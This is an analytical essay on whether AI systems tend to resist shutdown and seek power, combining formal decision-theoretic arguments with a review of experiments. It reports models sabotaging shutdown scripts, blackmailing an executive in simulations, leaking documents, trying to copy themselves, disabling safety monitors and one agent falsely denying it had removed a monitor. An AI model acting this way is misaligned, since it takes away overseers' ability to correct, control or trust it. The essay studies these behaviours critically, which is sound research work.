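Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent. The agent has a 0.6 chance of finishing if it lets people switch it off whenever they like, and a 0.9 chance if it resists, so resisting raises the expected value of the task from 6 to 9. If the effort, risk and damage to other things the agent cares about amount to a loss of 4, resisting leaves it with 5 on average, so it should comply. If the loss is only 2, resisting leaves it with 7, so it should resist. Survival is equally useful in both cases. The vole under cover faces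 the same kind of decision when it sees food in the open.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says that becoming a billionaire might help him pursue his ends but isn't worth the time to him. Some people have replied that a superintelligence could get such things easily. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems right about some drawbacks but not others. Greater ability probably does reduce the effort of resisting shutdown, but it doesn't weaken an agent's objection to disobeying people.

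Thorstad argues that predictions of catastrophe require *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things such as power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. His weaker claim, Goal Pursuit, is that many such agents would be likely to pursue these things, but not necessarily that far. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, for example, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most of us wouldn't enjoy ruling it.

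He describes two ways an agent's values could be bad enough to lead to catastrophe. The agent might care much too little about harm to people, as if the cost of resistance fell from 4 to 2. Or it might value its own goal so highly that the goal outweighs the harm. If the task were worth 20 instead of 10, resistance would gain the agent 6, which is more than the cost of 4. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also, strictly speaking, have the wrong values, but it would be no threat.

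### Most goals favour keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power, whatever their goals. In the best-known attempt, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to do well from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

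$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E\,[\,V^*_R(s) - R(s)\,]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in state *s*, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

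They then prove that states with more options have at least as much power for most rewards, and that moving towards more options tends to be optimal. "Most" here means most of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to states. For example, an agent that cares only about where it ends up might be able either to shut down for good or to enter a corridor leading to three rooms. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. Shutdown is best in 6 of them and one of the rooms is best in the other 18, so in this sense most goals favour avoiding shutdown. With 99 rooms, a room would be best in 99 per cent of the orders.

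The result isn't true by definition. In one of the paper's examples, a move to a state with a power of 2/3 is more likely to be optimal than a move to a state with a power of 3/4.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result from perfect planners to any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, even one that always picks the lowest reward. In the example with three rooms, that agent would also avoid shutdown in 18 of the 24 possible orders of the end states, because shutdown is the worst end state in only 6. The result therefore depends much more on the number of end states than on how rational the agent is.

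Thorstad uses this against the theorem. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of linked states that an agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still three rooms, the same counting method implies that going to Dreamland is best for ten thirteenths of goals. Thorstad accepts the objection that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same, but then we can't judge how attractive shutdown is by counting states either.

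He also objects that counting rearranged goals provides little evidence about which goals an agent is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime.

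Counting every arrangement equally has the same problem as assuming that mutation supplies every form equally often. Selection soon separated the sizes of *Bicyclus* eyespots but not their colours, and nobody could have learned this by counting the conceivable wings. Researchers likewise have to find out which goals training tends to produce.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources at others' expense is a conjecture. Thorstad adds that power, as they define it, is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want it in order to save the whales.

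### What follows if goals are random?

Gallow grants that an AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what a rational agent would then do. He lets the agent care about everything that happens, including how it reaches an outcome, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent cares only about the states it visits. In a single choice between two options, such as staying on or shutting down, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either.

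He does find three biases in more complicated choices. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. For example, an agent might choose between one act with a certain result and two acts that are each equally likely to have any of four results. If its desires follow a normal distribution, it picks the certain act about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. The value of each uncertain act is an average of four random values, which tends to be middling, so it is less often the best. This bias doesn't clearly favour survival, because the future may be harder to predict with a powerful new agent in it than without one.

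The agent is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose that it can choose between *a* and *b* later, or change its desires now so that it will choose *a*. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves it with only one. If all three outcomes (*a* or *b* with its current desires, and *a* with changed desires) are equally likely to be the best, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Gallow says that this supports one item on Bostrom's list.

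The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. Only one of the ten possible plans takes the first prize, so an agent with random desires will wait on the first day nine times out of ten.

Gallow shows that an agent biased towards having more choices need not try to stay alive. In his example, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so the agent is more likely to risk its life than to take the safe option. Such an agent will protect itself only when safety leads to more choices.

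Gallow claims only that this argument doesn't show that catastrophe is the default outcome, not that AI systems are safe. He also thinks it's fair to suspect that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something random, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument.

### A limited defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim about convergent drives. He treats power as the range of outcomes, including gambles between outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, so it can bring about whatever its destruction would have led to, and usually much else. Survival is therefore at least as good as destruction for any goal, and typically better. An agent that gains from surviving will accept some sacrifice or risk to survive, provided it is small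 enough.

Gallow and Tarsney differ here largely because of what they let the agent care about. Tarsney assumes, with some acknowledged idealisation, that an agent's being destroyed leads to the same results as its staying alive but idle. Gallow allows the agent to prefer one to the other for its own sake, and the ranking then disappears. Tarsney's assumption seems reasonable for an agent that cares only about, say, the number of paperclips in the world, but it is less reasonable for one that developers have trained to let people switch it off.

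Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to a half and leave the others at a sixth each.

| | Ruling one out | Boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 | **1** | 5/6 |
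| An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 | 1/3 | **1/2** |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while the one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. We need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which option it will choose.

Such comparisons matter less when an agent could get nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. Tarsney thinks most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted to seek such power, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to pursue it. If AI systems instead operate among many rivals, as people do, the theory may predict little about them. In the hawk–dove game, too, the presence of rivals makes it best to back down most of the time.

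Gaining power also doesn't always take it from someone else. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney's best reply to the sceptics is that even odds of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good answer to anyone who takes comfort from Gallow's even odds, though it gives no reason to think that real AI systems have random goals, and Tarsney doesn't claim that they do.

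### Habits from training

The results about planning apply to a trained system only if it pursues what its training rewarded. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes this condition in its prediction that trained systems will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on.

AI systems don't always pursue the reward they were trained on. Thorstad describes a system that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. In new versions of the game with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Like birds that sit on giant eggs, it followed a rule that had worked well where the system learned it, though Thorstad doesn't compare it to an animal. Even a system that pursues its reward may not do what its designers want. One learned to put a bucket over its head because it was rewarded for having few dry tomato plants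 in sight.

Self-protection could arise in a similar way. If interruptions lower a system's score and it can act to prevent them, training will strengthen the behaviour that prevents them, even if the system has no concept of itself. But if nobody interrupts the system during training, or it can't affect when they do, self-protection makes no difference to its score and training can't favour it directly. Self-protection might still appear as a by-product of a general habit of finishing tasks. Researchers need to know what happened in training to tell these possibilities apart, much as biologists need to know the conditions an animal's ancestors lived in.

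Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on more varied material. He told GPT-4o, which was not the best model available to him, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but much weaker evidence about what it would do halfway through a long task, when nobody has pointed out that the next step is wrong.

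### Wolves or dogs?

The argument from competition is explicitly evolutionary. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He expects companies and governments that want to beat their rivals to adopt the most effective agents and hand them more and more decisions. He also expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

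*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly when it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Competition could plausibly favour such an AI even if it had no tendency to protect itself. Evidence that AIs are becoming more influential is therefore not yet evidence of a survival drive.

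In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people decide which dogs breed. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder. They point out that people control which AI systems get successors, and that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself.

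They add that developers borrow ideas from one another and redesign whole systems at once, so AI systems, unlike animals, don't descend from a few parents by small changes. Commercial competition also doesn't always reward danger. Airlines compete for passengers who want to travel safely, and flying has become much safer.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could do the same with AI. The comparison with airlines works only if customers can see what they are choosing. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a company buying an AI system may not know that it would resist shutdown in some rare situation.

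In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They worry more about breeding than Boudry does. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that people can test complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing any genetics.

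But an AI system, unlike a dog, might know what it is being selected for. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system that understood its situation would try to hide its selfishness, but they object that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. Their objection works against Hendrycks's argument taken alone, but it fails if the selfishness comes from planning, because a system that has concluded it should survive already has a reason to hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich say they are leaving instrumental convergence out of their paper, so their argument can't rule out selfishness that arises this way.

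Boudry later argued that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, since its future spread doesn't depend on deception. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which expects developers to remove systems that show signs of deceit. If they do, a deceitful system that goes undetected has an advantage over one that is caught.

Both sides agree that AI systems could be dangerous if they escaped human control. Boudry and Friederich concede that superintelligent systems that reproduced on their own and competed for resources could be a grave danger, and compare them to domestic animals that have gone feral. Boudry repeated the point in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), writing that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues think the danger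 is closer, and cite reports of AI systems that copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They recognise that copying isn't enough for natural selection, because the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on.

### Foresight and design

In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry calls instrumental convergence a projection of our own evolved nature onto machines. He argues that animals have lasting drives that apply in every situation, whereas a chess program's "goal" covers a single game, and no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate. He is right about chess programs, but the planning argument depends on a goal that lasts long enough for shutdown to get in the way, not on evolved drives. Bostrom's example of a machine that counts grains of sand has no such drives. Tarsney points out that developers already build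 language models into agents that make plans and carry them out.

In one respect, usefulness is a better guide to what a planner will do than to what an animal will evolve. Selection is unlikely to take kangaroos through a worse gait to reach a better one, but a planner can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. It also doesn't have to wait for a mutation, and it can respond to a threat that none of its predecessors met.

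In another respect, usefulness is a worse guide for AI than for wild animals, because developers can choose what to reward and which systems to keep, while nobody chooses what counts as fitness for a wild animal. Boudry suggests giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running, with a reward of zero for any resistance to shutdown. In the example of the task worth 10, the agent would then earn nothing by resisting and 6 on average by complying. This works only if the system ends up with the goal its designers wrote down, which did not happen with the system that collected keys.

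How a system came to protect itself also affects when it will stop. If the penalty for resisting shutdown rises from 2 to 4, a planner should give up resisting. A system that acquired the habit in training, or inherited it from systems that spread because they had it, may keep resisting.

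## How well do experiments confirm convergent AI drives?

In 2025 the laboratory Palisade Research reported that some AI models had sabotaged a shutdown script and gone on solving maths problems. This looks a lot like what Omohundro predicted of his chess robot. But people can mean more or less by the prediction, and Orzack and Sober's three claims about natural selection carry over to AI fairly easily. Let the *instrumental value* of something be how much it would help a system achieve its goal. Someone might then claim that:

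1. Instrumental value has some influence on what AI systems do.
2. It is an important influence, so predictions that ignore it will often be badly wrong.
3. It is enough to predict what they do, so anyone who knows a system's goal and circumstances can work out when it will resist shutdown or take resources.

To support the first claim, researchers have to show that systems resist more often when resisting would help them. To support the third, they would have to predict in advance how often systems will resist, and show that different models in the same position behave alike.

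### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade gave each model a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut the model down. A model that managed to carry on counted as resisting. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that in the first trials OpenAI's o3 disabled the script in 79 runs out of 100. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7 out of 100. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

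Palisade later tested thirteen models. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable ones (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had not been told to accept it. When told to comply, o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates don't describe current ones.

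Thorstad doesn't find the first result surprising, since the researchers had given the models a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it still resisted in 67 per cent of runs after the researchers explicitly told it to accept shutdown even if this interfered with the task.

Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, and called this survival behaviour. But a permanent shutdown removes any chance of finishing the task later, so a model whose only goal was to solve the maths problems would also have more reason to resist it.

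### Were the models just confused?

A simpler explanation is that the models had two instructions, to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting the model as complying only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down. Even just looking at some files or trying to hand in its answers early counted as not complying.

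| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| In advance, that it might get a warning and must comply | 84% |
| That shutdown takes priority over every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after it has handed in its answers | 100% |

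OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. With no failures in a thousand runs, the true failure rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3 per cent.

Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does, though the results don't rule out a mild preference for survival. The last version in the table removes the conflict between the instructions but keeps the shutdown, and the resistance disappears. Gould and Lewontin wanted this sort of control for the bluebird study.

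This result is still consistent with instrumental convergence, which also predicts that a model will comply once it has handed in its answers, because staying on then has no instrumental value. Confusion can't fully explain the other versions either. A model that didn't know which instruction took priority could have shut down, but Gemini mostly didn't. When it failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. Gemini was trying to complete its task, and the unclear instructions left nothing to hold it back.

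A commenter on the post made much the same argument. In the commenter's view, the model can work out that avoiding shutdown would help, but it gives more weight to an explicit order. Developers could suppress each unwanted behaviour with another instruction, but they would have to anticipate every one. One of the researchers replied that this is only "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model resists because shutdown would stop its current task. "General" convergence would be a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task, which training might instil. The commenter saw no need for a separate general tendency, since a model that reasons more will find that survival helps with more and more tasks.

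The commenter is right that the thesis doesn't require a separate wish to survive. But as the researcher points out, a model's behaviour in one task doesn't show how it will behave in others, especially when an instruction can outweigh the benefit.

Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions did not remove all resistance, and when Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording, it worked less well than DeepMind's own. The position of the instruction may also matter. According to Thorstad, Grok 4 resisted in only 2 per cent of runs when an instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade put its instructions sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing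 instructions to a model, and the position probably differed between the two sets of figures. If so, moving the instruction took Grok 4 from almost never resisting to almost always resisting, although shutdown would have left the same number of maths problems unfinished either way.

Thorstad takes the replacement test as evidence that models also comply when told the reason for a shutdown. The test can't show this, because the researchers added the reason to instructions that had already produced full compliance. Thorstad has stronger support for saying that Palisade studied a single task in which no one could come to serious harm, and that most of the thirteen models rarely resisted once they were instructed to comply.

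The shutdown tests therefore support the first claim. They also support the second, but only for a few models from 2025 and only without a clear instruction, since someone who ignored the unfinished task would have predicted o3's behaviour very badly. They count against the third claim, because models facing the same shutdown with the same instruction resisted at rates from zero to 72 per cent.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

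In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published simulations involving 16 models from several companies. Each model acted as an assistant in a fictional firm and could read the firm's emails. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown.

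The researchers had deliberately closed off less harmful ways for the models to reach their goals. Chin adds that telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not stop it. A high rate under these conditions shows what a model may do when it must either give up its goal or do something terrible, but not how often it would choose blackmail if it could also email the executive and ask for more time.

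In another scenario, the models had a goal that conflicted with the user's and could leak sensitive documents. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, reports that all 16 models leaked at least occasionally. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked in 4 per cent of runs and GPT-4o in 6 per cent, while GPT-4.1, the Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was made by the same company as 3.7, leaked in 99 or 100 per cent. Leaking would have served the goal equally well in every case, so that fact alone could not have predicted whether a given model would leak rarely or almost always.

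How strongly researchers emphasise the goal also affects the results. In December 2024 Apollo Research published tests of OpenAI's o1 in which it gave the model a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying that another model would soon replace it. Chin reports that o1 tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1 per cent. According to Fortune (2026), later work by Google DeepMind similarly found that self-preserving sabotage fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and companies almost never put such language in real prompts.

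Instrumental convergence predicts these results, because a planner should resist more when it values its goal more. But a model might also interpret an order to achieve a goal no matter what as permission to break rules. Separating these explanations would require raising the value of the goal without changing the tone of the order, for instance by making the unfinished task larger.

Newer models blackmail much less often in the original test, and recent Claude models hardly ever do. Chin describes a May 2026 study in which Anthropic cut Claude's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training it on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI.

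Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, then described four other failures in frontier models working as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling material and coaching whistleblowers. Chin thinks the same motive lies behind these failures. That is possible, but neither helping a user commit fraud nor coaching a whistleblower obviously helps a model survive. Unless someone shows that the models did these things to protect themselves or their goals, the failures are evidence of misbehaviour but not of a shared drive.

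### Copying people and stories

Language models learn from human writing, in which people fight to stay alive and fictional computers refuse to be switched off. A model given a scenario about an AI facing shutdown may continue it the way such stories usually go. Imitation could then produce the behaviour that Omohundro's theory predicts without any reasoning about goals.

The training that reduced blackmail gives some support to the idea that the model copies plots from stories, because the training material included stories in which an AI behaves well. But it also included explicit principles. Even if the stories alone had reduced the blackmail, they might have changed the model's values, not just which plot it copies.

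A 2026 University of California study looked at whether models would protect *other* models, which the researchers called peer preservation. Fortune reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a friendly history with. Song, one of the researchers, said that the prompts did not stress completing any task or goal, so the Google DeepMind finding can't easily explain the result.

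Instrumental convergence gives a system a reason to protect another only if the other is useful to it. A second article in Fortune (2026) mentions that models may be copying people's instinct to protect loved ones, or strangers they feel for. The researchers also suggested a general aversion to harming other agents. If models protect peers that are no use to them, some of what looks like self-preservation in other experiments may have the same source. A good test would compare how a model treats a peer whose work it needs with how it treats one whose work it doesn't need, when it has an equally friendly history with both.

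### Agents that switched off their monitors

Evidence from real work avoids the problem of contrived plots but is much harder to interpret. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) gives a detailed account of two incidents inside OpenAI, which the company described in October 2026. In the first, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build some tests from employees' feedback, and told it not to post messages in the company's chat application while it searched. A safety monitor stalled during the work. The agent first decided, correctly, that the rule did not cover safety alerts, but then reversed that decision and had the alerts suppressed.

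Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent was copying part of a program. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it passed the work to a subordinate agent with a looser instruction. Both Astra and the subordinate took the looser instruction as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked Astra whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

Both incidents fit the convergent-drive account, since a system with no monitor would be freer to pursue its goals. Misunderstood instructions could also explain them, particularly the first. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI also suggested the agents may simply have been too persistent, with no ill intent. The company said it had no satisfying explanation.

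Persistence is worth taking seriously on independent grounds, because developers train agents to keep working when something goes wrong. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company paused access while it strengthened the safeguards. Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took "concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success". Palisade suggested in 2025 that models might learn such behaviour from training on maths and coding, where they earn rewards mainly for correct final answers.

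Trained persistence is partly an alternative explanation to instrumental convergence and partly a mechanism that could produce the behavior instrumental convergence predicts. An agent that treats every obstacle alike will sometimes remove a monitor, but it will remove a broken printer driver just as readily, and it has no special interest in survival. Persistence also doesn't explain Astra's false answer very well, because the work was already done when Astra gave it.

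OpenAI plans to run paired tests to find out whether the agents fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it in particular. For example, one version of a task might include a safety monitor and the other some equally inconvenient ordinary software. If agents drop both equally often, carelessness or persistence is the likelier cause. If they drop the monitor more often, something about being monitored must be affecting their behavior. The company also plans to restart agents many times from the same point and to examine the models' internal activity.

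Restarting the agents should at least show how often they launch software with monitoring turned off. OpenAI has seen several other cases of this, but a count of incidents doesn't show how many similar jobs went normally. Until the tests are done, the incidents don't establish even the first claim, because nobody has compared how these agents behave when removing a monitor would help them and when it wouldn't.

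### Falling rates and suspicious models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5.

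This is the closest of these experiments to a test of resource-seeking, though a model that borrows a password to finish a job isn't necessarily trying to accumulate resources in general. The twelvefold difference between two models in one family is hard to reconcile with the third claim, since a password is just as useful to the newer model as to the older one. It also shows that more capable models don't always resist restrictions more, although the Palisade results might have suggested that they do.

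A low rate in tests doesn't establish that Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to do such things. Pogorelec adds that it more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being watched, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks it is unobserved.

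Doubt about whether a scenario is real can also make a model look worse. In a third of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply with the original shutdown warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle it had to solve. In the version with advance notice, far fewer runs went wrong, but the same possibility came up in 89 per cent of those that did. Google DeepMind measured this only in the runs that went wrong. If the possibility came up equally often when Gemini complied, it would not explain the failures to comply. Anthropic's blackmail study found the opposite effect, with Claude much more likely to resort to blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real.

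Neither study controlled whether the models took the scenario to be real or a test. A model that calls a scenario real may differ in other ways from one that calls it a test. It may have paid less attention to the details, for example. To measure the effect of suspicion, researchers would have to vary the clues that the scenario is a test and keep everything else the same.

A review by the evaluation group METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), raised the possibility that models' awareness of being tested had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

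Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic also had the right to veto it, although METR says its conclusions did not change before publication.

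Capabilities also affect the results of shutdown tests. A planner won't resist shutdown if it expects to fail, so a weak model may comply for the same reason that a small animal gives way to a large one. If so, we can't infer from its compliance that a stronger model with the same goals would comply too.

### Predicting the answer first

In each of these experiments, the researchers built situations in which resistance would plausibly help and counted how often models resisted. They did not first calculate how often a model should resist, so the results show that models sometimes resist, but not how much of that resistance instrumental value explains.

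A stronger test would work more like an optimality model. Suppose that each unsolved problem is worth one point to a model, that resisting shutdown works nine times in ten, and that the model loses a fixed number of points if it resists, whether or not this works. If *m* problems remain and the penalty is *c*, resisting pays when

$$0.9m > c$$

| Problems left | Expected gain from resisting | If the penalty is 2 points | If the penalty is 10 points |
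|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Comply | Comply |
| 5 | 4.5 | Resist | Comply |
| 20 | 18 | Resist | Resist |

If instrumental value is enough to predict what the model does, the model should resist in the three cases where resisting helps it achieve its goal and comply in the other three. If it only resists more often when more problems remain, that would support one of the weaker claims. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how many exceptions to allow.

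The rival explanations predict other patterns. If the model is confused about its instructions, changing the wording should matter more than changing the number of problems. If it has a trained habit of getting past obstacles, it should often resist even for one problem and a penalty of 10. If it is copying stories, it should resist less when the scenario describes the same event in dull technical language, with no mention of an AI or a shutdown. If it is playing along with what it takes to be a test, making the setting more realistic should change the result.

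A further version could test Bostrom's exception for programs that can copy themselves, by telling the model that an identical copy will finish the problems. The model should then stop resisting shutdown if it resisted only to get the maths problems finished, but not if it values its own survival. Google DeepMind's replacement test did not test this exception, because the newer model was meant to make shutdown seem worse, not to complete the work.

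The effect of a shutdown also depends on the task's deadline. A one-hour shutdown should hardly affect a task due in a month, but it may ruin one due in half an hour. To test for resource acquisition, researchers could offer a model more computing time than its task requires. If the task needs ten hours, a model that takes a thousand, with no use for the rest, would be much better evidence for a general drive to acquire resources than one that takes ten.

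A model that follows a points system is arguably just obeying the rules of a game, so researchers should repeat the test with goals that come from training instead of the prompt. They should also use several unrelated goals, because the thesis is about what very different goals have in common.

Researchers would have to keep the results for each model separate, just as Orzack and Sober wanted the results for each animal kept separate. Averages over scenarios can mislead too. Suppose a model goes through twenty scenarios fifty times each and resists in 30 of the 1,000 runs. It might have a small tendency to resist in every scenario, or it might comply in nineteen scenarios and resist in 30 of the 50 runs of the twentieth. The overall rate is 3 per cent either way, but in the second case the researchers should find out what is special about that scenario.

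The sixteen models are also not independent cases. Several may come from one company and share much of their training, like related wasps that inherited a habit from one ancestor. Chin argues that the evidence is stronger because three laboratories reached similar results with different methods. This agreement makes it less likely that the results came from one laboratory's mistake, but all three laboratories set out to provoke the behaviour and tested overlapping families of models.

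Realism is probably the hardest part, now that models so often suspect they are being tested. One approach is to start from real events. After incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions while instructed to carry out a cyberattack, Anthropic recreated one of the situations and tested newer models in it. OpenAI's plan to restart its agents from the same point goes further, because the files, instructions and earlier decisions would all come from real work. Researchers could then change one thing at a time, such as how much of the job remains or whether the monitor is in the way, and see whether the agent's choice changes.
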